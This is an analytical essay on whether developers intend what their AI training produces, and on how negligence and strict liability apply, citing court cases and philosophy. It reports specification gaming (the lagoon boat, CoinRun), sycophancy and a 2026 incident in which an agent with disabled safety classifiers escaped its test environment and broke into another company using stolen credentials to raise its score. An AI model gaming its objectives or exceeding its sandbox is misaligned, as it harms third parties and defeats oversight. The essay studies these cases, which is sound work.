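*On deviant causal chains* quotes Davidson's example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of another man on his rope. He realises that he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens, though he "never chose" to loosen it. The climber conceived of the result and wanted it, and his wanting it caused it, but he did not drop the man intentionally. For that, the desire has to lead to the result in the right way, and philosophers have found it very hard to say what that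 way is.

One suggestion is that the result must come about as the person planned. Keil objects that almost nothing happens exactly as planned, and most of the differences don't matter. Another suggestion is to let scientists discover which causal routes are normal. But no natural fact makes a route right or wrong. People draw that distinction according to what they want, as they do between a medicine's effects and its side effects. Davidson thought it hopeless to look for a complete definition, and Keil agrees.

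The same thing can happen in training. Suppose a developer wants short answers and adds a penalty for length, but a bug prevents the penalty from taking effect. Another bug cuts off the training examples after a hundred words, and the model learns to be brief from those. The developer pictured short answers, wanted them and got them from the run that was supposed to produce them. But the second bug made the answers short, so the developer did not do so intentionally, just as the gunman did not intentionally trample anybody.

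In CoinRun, the agent's behavior during training misleadingly matched what the researchers wanted. It collected the coin, but only because of where the coin was.

People do many things intentionally without understanding the mechanism, such as relieving a headache with aspirin. So these cases don't show that everything training produces is a fluke, even though developers rarely know how an optimizer will arrive at a behaviour. A developer who rewards short answers relies on the familiar fact that training usually produces more of what it rewards. If the model becomes brief because of the reward, the developer has made it brief intentionally, regardless of how the weights changed.

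Patent law doesn't need this distinction, because conception is complete before anything happens. Someone who invents a drug that works for an unexpected reason has still conceived the drug.

### Purpose, knowledge and virtual certainty

Criminal courts often have to decide whether people intended results they foresaw but did not aim at. Ashton summarizes the Model Penal Code's categories, which many US states have adapted. A person acts purposely if it is their "conscious object" to cause the result. They act knowingly if they are aware that the result is "practically certain", and recklessly if they consciously disregard a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" of it.

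Lawyers call purpose "direct intention". They call it "oblique intention" when a person does not want a result but knows it is virtually certain. The usual example is someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance money. The bomber doesn't need the passengers to die and might be glad if they survived, but knows an explosion would almost certainly kill them.

The leading English case is *R v Woollin* (1998), in which a father had thrown his baby son onto a hard surface and killed him. The prosecution did not claim that he wanted to kill or seriously injure the child, but the trial judge told the jury that it could convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords held that this test was too broad and reduced the conviction to manslaughter. Under its ruling, jurors may find that a defendant intended death or serious injury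 he did not want only if they are sure that it was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that he realised this.

By that standard, DeepSeek's developers obliquely intended the lower performance caused by the language reward, if their tests had shown that it was virtually certain. OpenAI's staff knew that sycophancy was a risk but, as far as their account shows, nobody thought the update was virtually certain to cause it. Knowing of a risk could at most raise the question of recklessness. But the mathematical model of bluffing gave a 98 percent chance of a particular outcome in some conditions, and a developer who believed such a forecast would have trouble denying oblique intention.

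How certain must the result be if the plan itself may fail? Ashton imagines a bomb that is unlikely to explode. If the chance is 10 percent, then

chance that passengers die, given that the bomber plants the bomb = 0.1

chance that passengers die, given that the bomb explodes = 1 (almost)

Ashton uses the second figure, because otherwise people could avoid a finding of intent by using unreliable bombs. The same reasoning applies to a training run that will probably fail. If a developer thinks the run has a 10 percent chance of making a product popular, and knows that a popular version would almost certainly flatter people, the developer obliquely intends the flattery, even if they think it unlikely overall.

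Oblique intent needs an exception for people who are trying to prevent the result they foresee. Ashton cites a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury but that the fire would be fatal. The father does not obliquely intend the injury. Similarly, a developer who adds a penalty for flattery may be practically certain that some flattery will remain, but it would be absurd to say that the developer intends it.

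Philosophers are more reluctant than lawyers to call a foreseen side effect intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts a case from Anscombe in which somebody is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after realising that the water is poisoned. On its account, the person poisons the inhabitants intentionally but does not intend to harm them. A company does much the same if it knows its model encourages angry users to act rashly and leaves it running because it is profitable. The company can hardly call the harm an accident, even if it does not intend it in the philosophers' sense.

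### Definitions written for algorithms

Ashton proposes definitions of intent that a court could apply to an AI system as well as to a person. Under the definition of direct intent, an agent intends a result if four conditions hold when it acts:

1. It could have done something else.
2. It can observe or infer the result.
3. By its own estimate, its action can foreseeably cause the result.
4. It aims at the result, or it could have done something that it expected to be less likely to cause it.

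The agent also directly intends whatever it must bring about to reach its goal. A bomber who wants the insurance money intends the plane to explode, because there is no claim unless it does. An agent can intend a result that is unlikely, or one it fails to bring about. Someone who fires at a distant person and hits them against the odds intended to hit them.

The second half of the fourth condition is too broad for goal-setters. DeepSeek's developers could have avoided the loss of performance by leaving out the language reward, so by Ashton's definition they directly intended the loss, even though they accepted it for the sake of something else. That erases much of the difference between direct and oblique intention. Ashton defends the condition as a reflection of what courts do when they can't observe what a defendant was thinking. If somebody knowingly points a loaded gun at another person's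 head and fires, we don't usually need further evidence of what they intended. But Ashton admits that an autonomous car that applied this rule too strictly might never drive at all.

The definitions depend on what the agent thought when it acted, and a program's creator may have acted long before anything goes wrong. In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program made sales at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange. The programmer had set that price nine months earlier so that the program could operate safely if market data disappeared. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued in court that a mistake made them void. The court looked at what the programmer had in mind when writing the program, because the program always gave the same output for the same input. It asked whether the programmer had known that anyone who accepted the price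 would be doing so by mistake, and had designed the program to take advantage of that. Nobody had proved this, so the court rejected the exchange's argument.

The case supports judging a goal-setter by what they had in mind when they chose the objective. It is an imperfect precedent for training because the programmer had chosen the price directly. Ashton cites the commentator Yeo, who argues that a system that learns its behaviour calls for a different approach, perhaps treating the programmer as an employer and the AI system as an agent.

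### Would they still have chosen the objective?

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by asking whether the agent would still act if the result were going to happen anyway. Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. But he would still want to start the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it.

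Let a be the action somebody took and a′ another action they could have taken. In the simplest version, they intended to cause a result by doing a if

value of a′, with the result guaranteed ≥ value of a

Both values depend on the person's own beliefs and preferences. Ward and colleagues add a condition for people who have several reasons. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and get a tax deduction, and none of these reasons would be enough alone. The test has to treat all three outcomes as guaranteed together. But it must leave out anything that makes no difference, such as the charity's newsletter, or every side effect would count as intended.

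Ward and colleagues apply the test to AI systems. The CoinRun agent had trained with coins only at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it kept running to the end, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for running there. An agent that had trained with coins in varied places did change course, which by this test means it had intended to get the coin. The people who trained the first agent had a different aim from the agent itself, and evidence about what one of them intended doesn't settle what the other intended.

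To apply the test to the goal-setter, let a be training on the chosen objective and a′ be training on another one. Suppose a company can reward its customer-service model either for reducing complaints or for solving problems. The company cares only about the number of complaints, values the first objective at 10 and the second at 6, and chooses the first. The model learns to answer slowly and hide the complaints form.

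If complaints were certain to fall just as far under the second objective, that objective would also be worth 10, so the company intended to reduce complaints. Slow answers don't affect the number of complaints, so guaranteeing slow answers under the second objective would leave its value at 6. They are therefore a side effect, even if the company foresaw them.

Whether the company intended to hide the form depends on what it believed. If managers expected complaints to fall because customers couldn't find the form, then hiding it would have served them just as well under the second objective, and its value would rise to 10. In that case, the company intended to hide the form as a means to its end. If nobody had thought of the form, it played no part in the company's choice of objective, and the company did not intend to hide it. So the test still requires the goal-setter to have pictured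 the result, but it also requires that the result gave them a reason to choose the objective.

Ashton describes two earlier theories by Max Kleiman-Weiner and others on which, roughly, people intend a result if they would have chosen differently without it. If the lagoon had contained no targets, OpenAI's researchers would still have trained the boat on the score, and would have been happier with what they got. If they had known that no boat trained on the score would finish a race, they would presumably have chosen something else. This suggests that they intended the boat to race, not to circle.

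The answers are less reliable when they come from somebody with a lot to lose. A company whose model has done harm will naturally say that it would have chosen the same objective even if the harm had not followed. What the company wrote when it chose the objective and what it did when it discovered the result are better evidence. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, which fits its statement that it did not want the flattery. But a company might withdraw a model because of bad publicity, and the fact that DeepSeek kept the self-checking doesn't show that it chose its objective to produce that behavior.

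Changing the facts in a hypothetical question can also change what a person or system considers. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, the added sentence drew attention to what the instructions were for, or gave harmlessness more weight. Likewise, developers may think about a harm for the first time when they are asked whether they would have used an objective if that harm had been impossible.

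The test also identifies only direct intention. As Ashton points out, theories of this kind imply that the plane bomber did not intend to kill the passengers. Anyone who thinks the bomber should count as a murderer has to add oblique intention separately.

### The chairman who didn't care

Ordinary people don't apply the counterfactual test consistently. Joshua Knobe showed this in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003) by giving a short story to 78 people in a Manhattan park. In one version, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Of the people who read this version, 82 percent said that the chairman had harmed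 the environment intentionally.

Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". The chairman was just as indifferent, but only 23 percent said he had helped the environment intentionally. Under Ward and colleagues' test, he intended neither the harm nor the help, since he would have started the programme for the profits alone.

Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with several thousand participants in *Many Labs 2* (2018), a large international replication project, and found a stronger effect than the original study had. Leslie, Knobe and Cohen found a similar pattern in preschool children in 2006.

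The simplest explanation is that people decide whether a side effect was intentional partly by judging whether it was bad. Some critics think this is a mistake people make because they want to blame the chairman. Others think people are responding to something real, because a person who ignores a good reason to stop shows more about themselves than a person who ignores an extra reason to go ahead. Bratman had left room for such results in 1984, when he argued that our interest in responsibility can properly affect which actions we call intentional, but not what we say the person intended. On that view, the participants could call the harm intentional without supposing that the chairman set out to cause it.

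In the experiment, the vice-president had told the chairman exactly what would happen, so it doesn't show that people would call a result intentional if the person responsible hadn't pictured it. It is therefore more relevant to a developer who ignores a warning about flattery than to OpenAI's researchers in the boat case.

This could matter a good deal in court. Ashton quotes the English judge Lord Bridge, who advised trial judges to avoid explaining intent and leave it to "the jury's good sense". If jurors reason like the people in the park, two developers who ignored equally clear forecasts could get different verdicts on what they did intentionally, depending on whether the jurors disliked the side effect.

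## Who answers for a result that nobody conceived?

The chairman in Knobe's story knew that his programme would harm the environment. Developers often don't know that their model will cause harm, and it may do something nobody had thought of. If an engineer asks an AI system for an original transaxle and gets a complete design, the invention may have no inventor under US patent law. The same reasoning would be much more troubling if it left nobody to answer for a harmful result.

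### Infringing a patent without conceiving anything

Courts use conception to decide who deserves a patent, but not to decide who has infringed one. A company infringes directly if it makes, uses or sells a patented invention without permission, even if it has never heard of the patent. Suppose the AI system's transaxle matches one that a rival has patented. The toy company infringes if it sells the transaxle, even though nobody there conceived the design or meant to copy it.

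The law requires more to hold a company liable for getting somebody else to infringe. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered the conduct of Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company that had bought a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha supplied the copies to Sunbeam, which sold them in the United States. Pentalpha also hired a lawyer to look for patents that its fryer might infringe, but it didn't tell the lawyer it had copied SEB's, and the lawyer didn't find SEB's patent.

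The Court held that inducing infringement requires knowledge that the encouraged acts infringe a patent, or wilful blindness to that fact. A wilfully blind person believes there is a high probability that something is true and takes deliberate steps to avoid finding out. Pentalpha met that test, though the Court said ignoring a known risk would not have been enough.

This rule partly closes the loophole that *Genentech* would open if courts used it to assign blame. A developer who strongly suspects that a model flatters people in distress, and tells testers to check only its spelling, acts like Pentalpha. But a developer who never suspected anything isn't wilfully blind, however careless.

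There is good reason to make credit harder to earn than blame. Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023) that using a language model reduces the credit people deserve for good results more than the blame they deserve for bad ones. Credit depends largely on skill and effort, which the model can replace, but people can be blamed for carelessness, which takes neither. Someone who publishes a false accusation without checking it is careless whether they or a model wrote it.

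In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues asked 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore how much credit or blame someone deserved for producing something beneficial or harmful with a standard language model, with a model personalised on that person's earlier work, or with no AI. Participants generally gave users of the personalised model more credit for beneficial results than they gave users of the standard one. The type of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception among the Chinese participants. This suggests that people treat a person's own contribution as more important for credit than for blame. The experiment covered only users, and the public might judge developers differently.

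If conception doesn't make someone answerable for harm, something else must. Martin Hilbert thinks it is intention.

### Five layers of human choices

Hilbert notes that machine learning can't start until somebody specifies an objective. Even in "unsupervised" learning, where nobody labels the data, a researcher decides what the system should get better at. Other people then choose the data, the audience and the safeguards, so the output is a "composite of layered human intents". Hilbert concludes that courts should trace these choices, grade each party's responsibility by how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the harm was, and divide liability accordingly.

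| Layer | Who acts | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investors and developers | What training should improve |
| 1. Training and alignment | Developers | The data, the model's design and the feedback that shapes its habits |
| 2. Deployment | The company that offers the product | The audience, standing instructions, safeguards and warnings |
| 3. Use | Users | What to ask for, and whether to get round the safeguards |
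| 4. Duty of care | Users and operators | Whether to watch for harm and correct it |

A healthcare algorithm that Hilbert cites shows how the layers can help assign responsibility. Its designers wanted to find patients who needed extra care, but they used past healthcare costs as a proxy for need. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so the algorithm passed over some of them. A hospital that relied on the scores made a choice at Layer 2, but the bias came from the objective at Layer 0, which the hospital may have been unable to inspect.

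Hilbert compares two dice to explain how responsibility should vary. The maker of a one-sided die knows how it will land and intends that result. The maker of a fair six-sided die chooses the range of results and their odds, but not any particular roll. A language model is like a die with a huge number of sides. Its developers shaped the odds but did not choose the words that any user would see.

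Now suppose that rolling the same number five times in a row causes damage. Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01 percent, and suggests that a clear warning might then shift responsibility from the maker to the person rolling. But 0.01 percent is the chance for one particular number. In his example any number will do, so

chance of five in a row = 6 × (1/6)^5 = 1/1,296, or about 0.08 percent

That is still a small risk for one person. But if 10,000 people each roll five times, about eight of them will cause damage on average, and the chance that none will is less than 1 in 2,000. So the maker can be practically certain that somebody will be hurt without knowing who.

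Criminal law usually treats practical certainty about a side effect as knowledge. A firm that builds enough skyscrapers can be just as certain that a worker will eventually die, but few people would say it knowingly kills. They would ask whether the firm took proper precautions and whether the buildings were worth the risk. For a model with hundreds of millions of users, almost any rare failure will happen to somebody, so the same questions seem more useful than asking whether the developer was certain.

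### From the objective to its products

Hilbert is right that every learning system starts from a human intention, but this proves less than he suggests. Harmless systems start that way too, so a court can't use the premise to distinguish a developer who should pay from one who shouldn't. The premise also can't explain why runs in the sycophancy experiment ended differently when the researchers' intentions were the same each time.

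Intending an objective also doesn't mean intending everything that satisfies it. Hilbert relies on Anscombe's remark that people can't take a means to their end and then pretend they didn't intend the means. That applies to managers who hide a complaints form to reduce complaints, but not to OpenAI's researchers, who never chose circling a lagoon as a means to anything.

One of Hilbert's own examples is more difficult. In 2026, an operator deliberately switched off an AI agent's safety classifiers and tested its hacking ability. The agent broke out of its test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of an unrelated company. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of its actions over four and a half days, all of them part of an attempt to score higher on the test. Hilbert argues that a person's responsibility deepens when a system behaves unexpectedly in pursuit of a goal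 that person gave it. That seems right here, because switching off the safeguards on a system that can hack, and asking only for a high score, creates an obvious risk that it will hack something it shouldn't. The operator's responsibility doesn't depend on having intended a break-in.

Hilbert also uses the word "intention" too broadly. He describes each layer as the deliberate act of an identifiable person, but nobody chose Google's misplaced penalty, and layer 4 includes failures to act, which may come from inattention. "Layered human choices and mistakes" would be a more accurate description.

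He concedes much of this. He writes that hardly anyone intends a harmful output and that liability doesn't require such intent. In his view, it is enough that a party's deliberate decisions made that *category* of output a foreseeable risk, and that the party chose to take that risk. This standard is sensible, but it rests mostly on foreseeability, so a court could adopt it without accepting that a model's output expresses anyone's intention.

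Hilbert's claim that US courts are converging on his view also calls for some caution. Of his four main cases, only *K.G.M. v. Meta* had reached a jury, and the other three produced rulings on whether claims could proceed. He discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, and he thanks Matt Bergman, whose law centre represents K.G.M. He is therefore not a neutral observer of those cases, though this doesn't refute his argument.

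### Is there a gap?

Andreas Matthias reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour. When a machine keeps learning, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do. It would then be unfair to hold either of them responsible, so nobody is responsible.

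In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the problem into four gaps in responsibility. There may be nobody who is culpable for a harm, nobody who can explain a decision to the people it affects, nobody who can account for it to the public, or nobody who feels obliged to prevent the harm. A company can pay full compensation and still leave some of these gaps open, for example if an injured person's family wants an explanation that no engineer can give.

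In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that any such gap exists. He argues that responsibility takes several forms, and that people's ways of holding each other responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. A simpler reply to Matthias is that releasing an unpredictable machine can itself be a deliberate and blameworthy act. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a park is to blame partly because they can't predict where it will go.

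Matthias could answer that many learning machines are much more useful than a loose tiger, and that a manufacturer who tests one thoroughly before releasing it does nothing wrong. This leaves a real but smaller gap, the cases where everybody took reasonable care and somebody was hurt anyway. Such accidents happen without AI too, and the law can make someone pay for them even if nobody deserves blame.

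*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* warns that blame may fall on the wrong people or on nobody. It argues that courts can usually find someone to hold responsible when the user controls the system or the manufacturer can foresee what it will do. An AI agent that adapts to its users is harder for them to control and harder for the manufacturer to predict. Blame may then fall on whoever is nearest, a problem that Madeleine Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The paper's example is a Tesla driver who pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a fatal crash that happened while he was using Autopilot.

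At other times, a company may profit from an AI agent and escape liability for it. Suppose a hiring agent starts to discriminate in ways that reflect neither company policy nor any employee's wishes. *Fluid Agency* calls this an "enterprise responsibility gap". But it acknowledges that US anti-discrimination law can make an employer liable for a hiring tool's unequal effects, even if an outside vendor built the tool. This liability doesn't depend on what anyone intended, so it can cover the hiring agent.

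The paper proposes "functional equivalence". When reasonable records can't separate a person's contribution from the AI system's, the law would treat the two as equivalent and assign rights and responsibilities to the people who organised the work. In patent law, somebody who set up the search, verified the result and reduced it to practice would be the inventor, even if the AI system had supplied the key idea. In dangerous fields, developers and the companies using their systems might be liable without proof of fault, but less liable if they had followed good practice. For widespread smaller harms, a fund could compensate people without a lawsuit, as one already does for vaccine injuries in the United States.

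Under this proposal, goal-setters would get more credit and more liability, which at least makes it hard for a company to claim an AI system's successes and disown its failures. The proposal suits a person who works back and forth with an AI agent better than a developer who trains a model, because good records of a training run can show which objective the developers chose and which behaviours they asked for, so their contribution may be separable from the optimizer's. The liability part rests on who is best placed to control the risk in advance. That would matter just as much if everyone's contribution were clear, so this part doesn't really depend on equivalence either.

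In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from the AI system's own lack of intentions. Many laws make liability depend on somebody's state of mind. For example, a US politician who sues a newspaper for defamation must prove that the newspaper knew a story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If a chatbot invents the story, perhaps nobody had either state of mind, and the company behind the chatbot might escape liability.

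Ayres and Balkin want courts to use objective standards instead. A court could compare the AI system's conduct with reasonable conduct, or presume that the system intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and companies who design and use the system would be responsible for it, and they should not owe less care because they used an AI agent rather than a human one.

A presumed intention is a fiction. It may be acceptable for deciding whether a company should pay for a false story, but it would be a poor reason to send an engineer to prison. For most accidents the fiction is unnecessary, because a court can ask whether the people involved took reasonable care.

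### Fault without intent

A company might train an app to plan walks and reward it when people finish quickly. The app could then learn to send walkers across a beach that floods at high tide, even though nobody at the company intended or thought of that route.

The company was reckless if its staff realised that the app might well suggest dangerous routes and released it anyway without good reason. Recklessness still depends on what somebody had in mind, but it requires awareness of a serious risk rather than a definite idea of the beach route.

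The company was negligent if a reasonable company in its position would have taken more care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that checking routes against tide tables would cost $50,000 and would remove a 2 percent chance of an accident costing $10 million. The expected loss is $200,000, so the company should have checked.

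But P is hard to estimate for a behaviour that nobody has imagined. Courts ease this difficulty by asking whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh had left an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy took a lamp inside, and it fell into the manhole and caused an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed the claim because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

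Foreseeing the class of result is often enough for negligence, though having only the class in mind may not be enough for conception. For example, a company that could have foreseen dangerous routes can't excuse itself by saying it never thought about tides.

A reasonable developer should also foresee more as people publish their failures. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, points to the chatbot Tay, which Microsoft took down within 24 hours in 2016 after the bot began producing Nazi propaganda, and to the factual errors of Google's Bard. Krook argues that after launches like these, big technology companies can readily foresee similar problems in new products. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's account of its boat has made specification gaming more foreseeable for everyone who has trained a model since.

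The rule needs some limit, because it is always foreseeable that a model might do something bad. Before Betley and colleagues published their experiment in 2025, few developers could have been expected to know that training a model on insecure code might make it hostile in unrelated conversations. A developer who repeats that training today has much less of an excuse, because they have good reason to test for hostile answers that the earlier developers lacked, even if none of them wanted or imagined such answers.

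Negligence can be hard to prove even when the harm was foreseeable. The injured person normally has to show what the company should have done differently, but a harmful answer from a model with billions of weights may be impossible to trace to one training decision. Hilbert favours presuming the system defective when it causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company shows that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. This presumption seems fair when the company holds nearly all the evidence.

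Under strict liability, the company would have to pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Courts have long applied this rule to people who keep wild animals. It suits results that nobody conceived because it doesn't depend on what anybody knew or should have known. It also gives companies a reason to look for risks that a court would not have blamed them for missing. But it can make useful products more expensive or keep them off the market, and it compensates victims without identifying anyone who did wrong.

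Strict liability for products often still depends partly on what could have been known. In design-defect cases, many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which is close to a negligence test. The European Union's new product liability directive covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and injured people won't have to prove negligence. But a manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. A developer can't use this defence just because its own staff never thought of the problem.

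### After somebody notices

A month after the walking app's release, a user reports that the tide cut her off from the shore. An engineer enters the same starting point and gets the same route. The company now has a definite idea of what its app does. If it changes nothing and another walker gets into trouble, it can no longer say nobody had thought of the danger, and a court could well find it reckless. If accidents are practically certain, the company is acting with knowledge of them.

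The date of discovery matters here, as the date of recognition does in patent law. Finding the beach route in June doesn't make the company reckless in May. But it may have been negligent then, because it should already have discovered the route. Patent law has no equivalent of this negligence, and Peter Cooper got no credit for a fibril length he could easily have measured.

Blame can also follow from less awareness than recognition requires. In a negligence case, even a warning as vague as the one OpenAI's testers gave about GPT-4o can be a reason to investigate, and a company that ignores it may be at fault for what an investigation would have found.

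People can even acquire a duty to deal with something they neither made nor wanted. Hilbert compares a company's duty to monitor its AI agents with *Boston v. Athearn* (2014), a Georgia case about a boy who helped create a fake Facebook profile to mock a classmate. His parents learned about it from his school and punished him, but the profile stayed up for another 11 months. The state's appeals court held that a jury could find the parents negligent for failing to do more after the school contacted them, though their position before then was different.

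A company that discovers a problem doesn't always have to withdraw its product. The walking app's makers might only need to add a tide check and warn users in the meantime, especially if walkers would otherwise rely on worse maps. But a company that has published a model's weights can't get them back. It can only issue a warning and offer a corrected version, so it should take more care before publication.

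Some AI companies say that they learn about their models partly by releasing them. Hilbert argues that these companies have an especially strong duty to watch for harm and to compensate people quickly. This is reasonable, since the company benefits from the lessons while its users bear part of the risk. A duty to watch also reduces the incentive to remain ignorant, which would otherwise grow as the penalty for knowing about harm increased.

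### *K.G.M. v. Meta*

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided a case against companies accused of designing their products to hold people's attention. K.G.M., the 20-year-old plaintiff, said that she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this worsened her mental health. Section 230, a US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Her lawyers therefore focused on design features such as autoplay and endless feeds (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social media addiction*, 2026).

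The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta contained seven questions. Jurors had to decide whether Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, whether it knew or reasonably should have known that the platform was likely to be dangerous to minors, and whether it failed to give an adequate warning. They also had to decide whether its negligence and its failure to warn were each a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They answered yes to every question. They did not have to decide whether anyone at Meta wanted to harm her or had pictured what happened to her.

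The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the total was $4.2 million, and the share of Google, which owns YouTube, was $1.8 million. For the punitive damages, the jury found that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". In California, malice can consist of despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, which is closer to recklessness than to intent, so the finding does not necessarily mean that the companies intended harm.

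On June 9, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial. According to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026), she held that Section 230 doesn't address the companies' design choices, and noted that the jurors had repeatedly been told not to consider content. A press release from K.G.M.'s side, the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Meta had shown "a willful and conscious disregard" for minors' rights and safety.

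The verdict is good evidence that a US jury will hold a company liable for foreseeable harm without finding that anyone intended it. It is weaker evidence about harm from behaviour that a company's staff never conceived. People at Meta and Google designed the endless feeds and autoplay and knew what those features did. A recommendation algorithm that learns to increase engagement is more like the boat, because nobody decides in advance which video it will show to which child. Hilbert counts the decision to maximise engagement among the design choices that K.G.M. could challenge. But if the jurors followed their instructions, they could consider the objective and the features around it, but not the content that the algorithm had selected for her, which was much of what the optimizer had found.

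The verdict may be overturned. Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported YouTube's appeal a week later. Meta argues that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to one app, and that the claims improperly try to get around Section 230 and the constitutional right to free speech. No appeals court has yet ruled on these arguments in K.G.M.'s case. In August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed Meta's Section 230 appeals in related cases (*People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2026), but only because Meta had no right to appeal at that stage.

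A second test trial in Los Angeles ended without a verdict. Meta settled on October 30, during jury selection, as Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reported. That left Snap, the company behind Snapchat, as the only defendant, and it settled during the trial, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Four school districts have done less well. A California appeals court refused to revive their negligence and nuisance claims against Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

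Kuhl's distinction between design and content would be much harder to apply to a chatbot, because the company's own model writes the content. Hilbert describes a 2025 ruling in a lawsuit against Character Technologies over a chatbot that told an infatuated teenager to "come home to me as soon as possible, my love". The judge treated the entire chatbot as a product and was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that its output was speech. Jurors in such a case could hardly set aside what the model had written, so they would have to consider whether its makers should answer for words that none of them chose.
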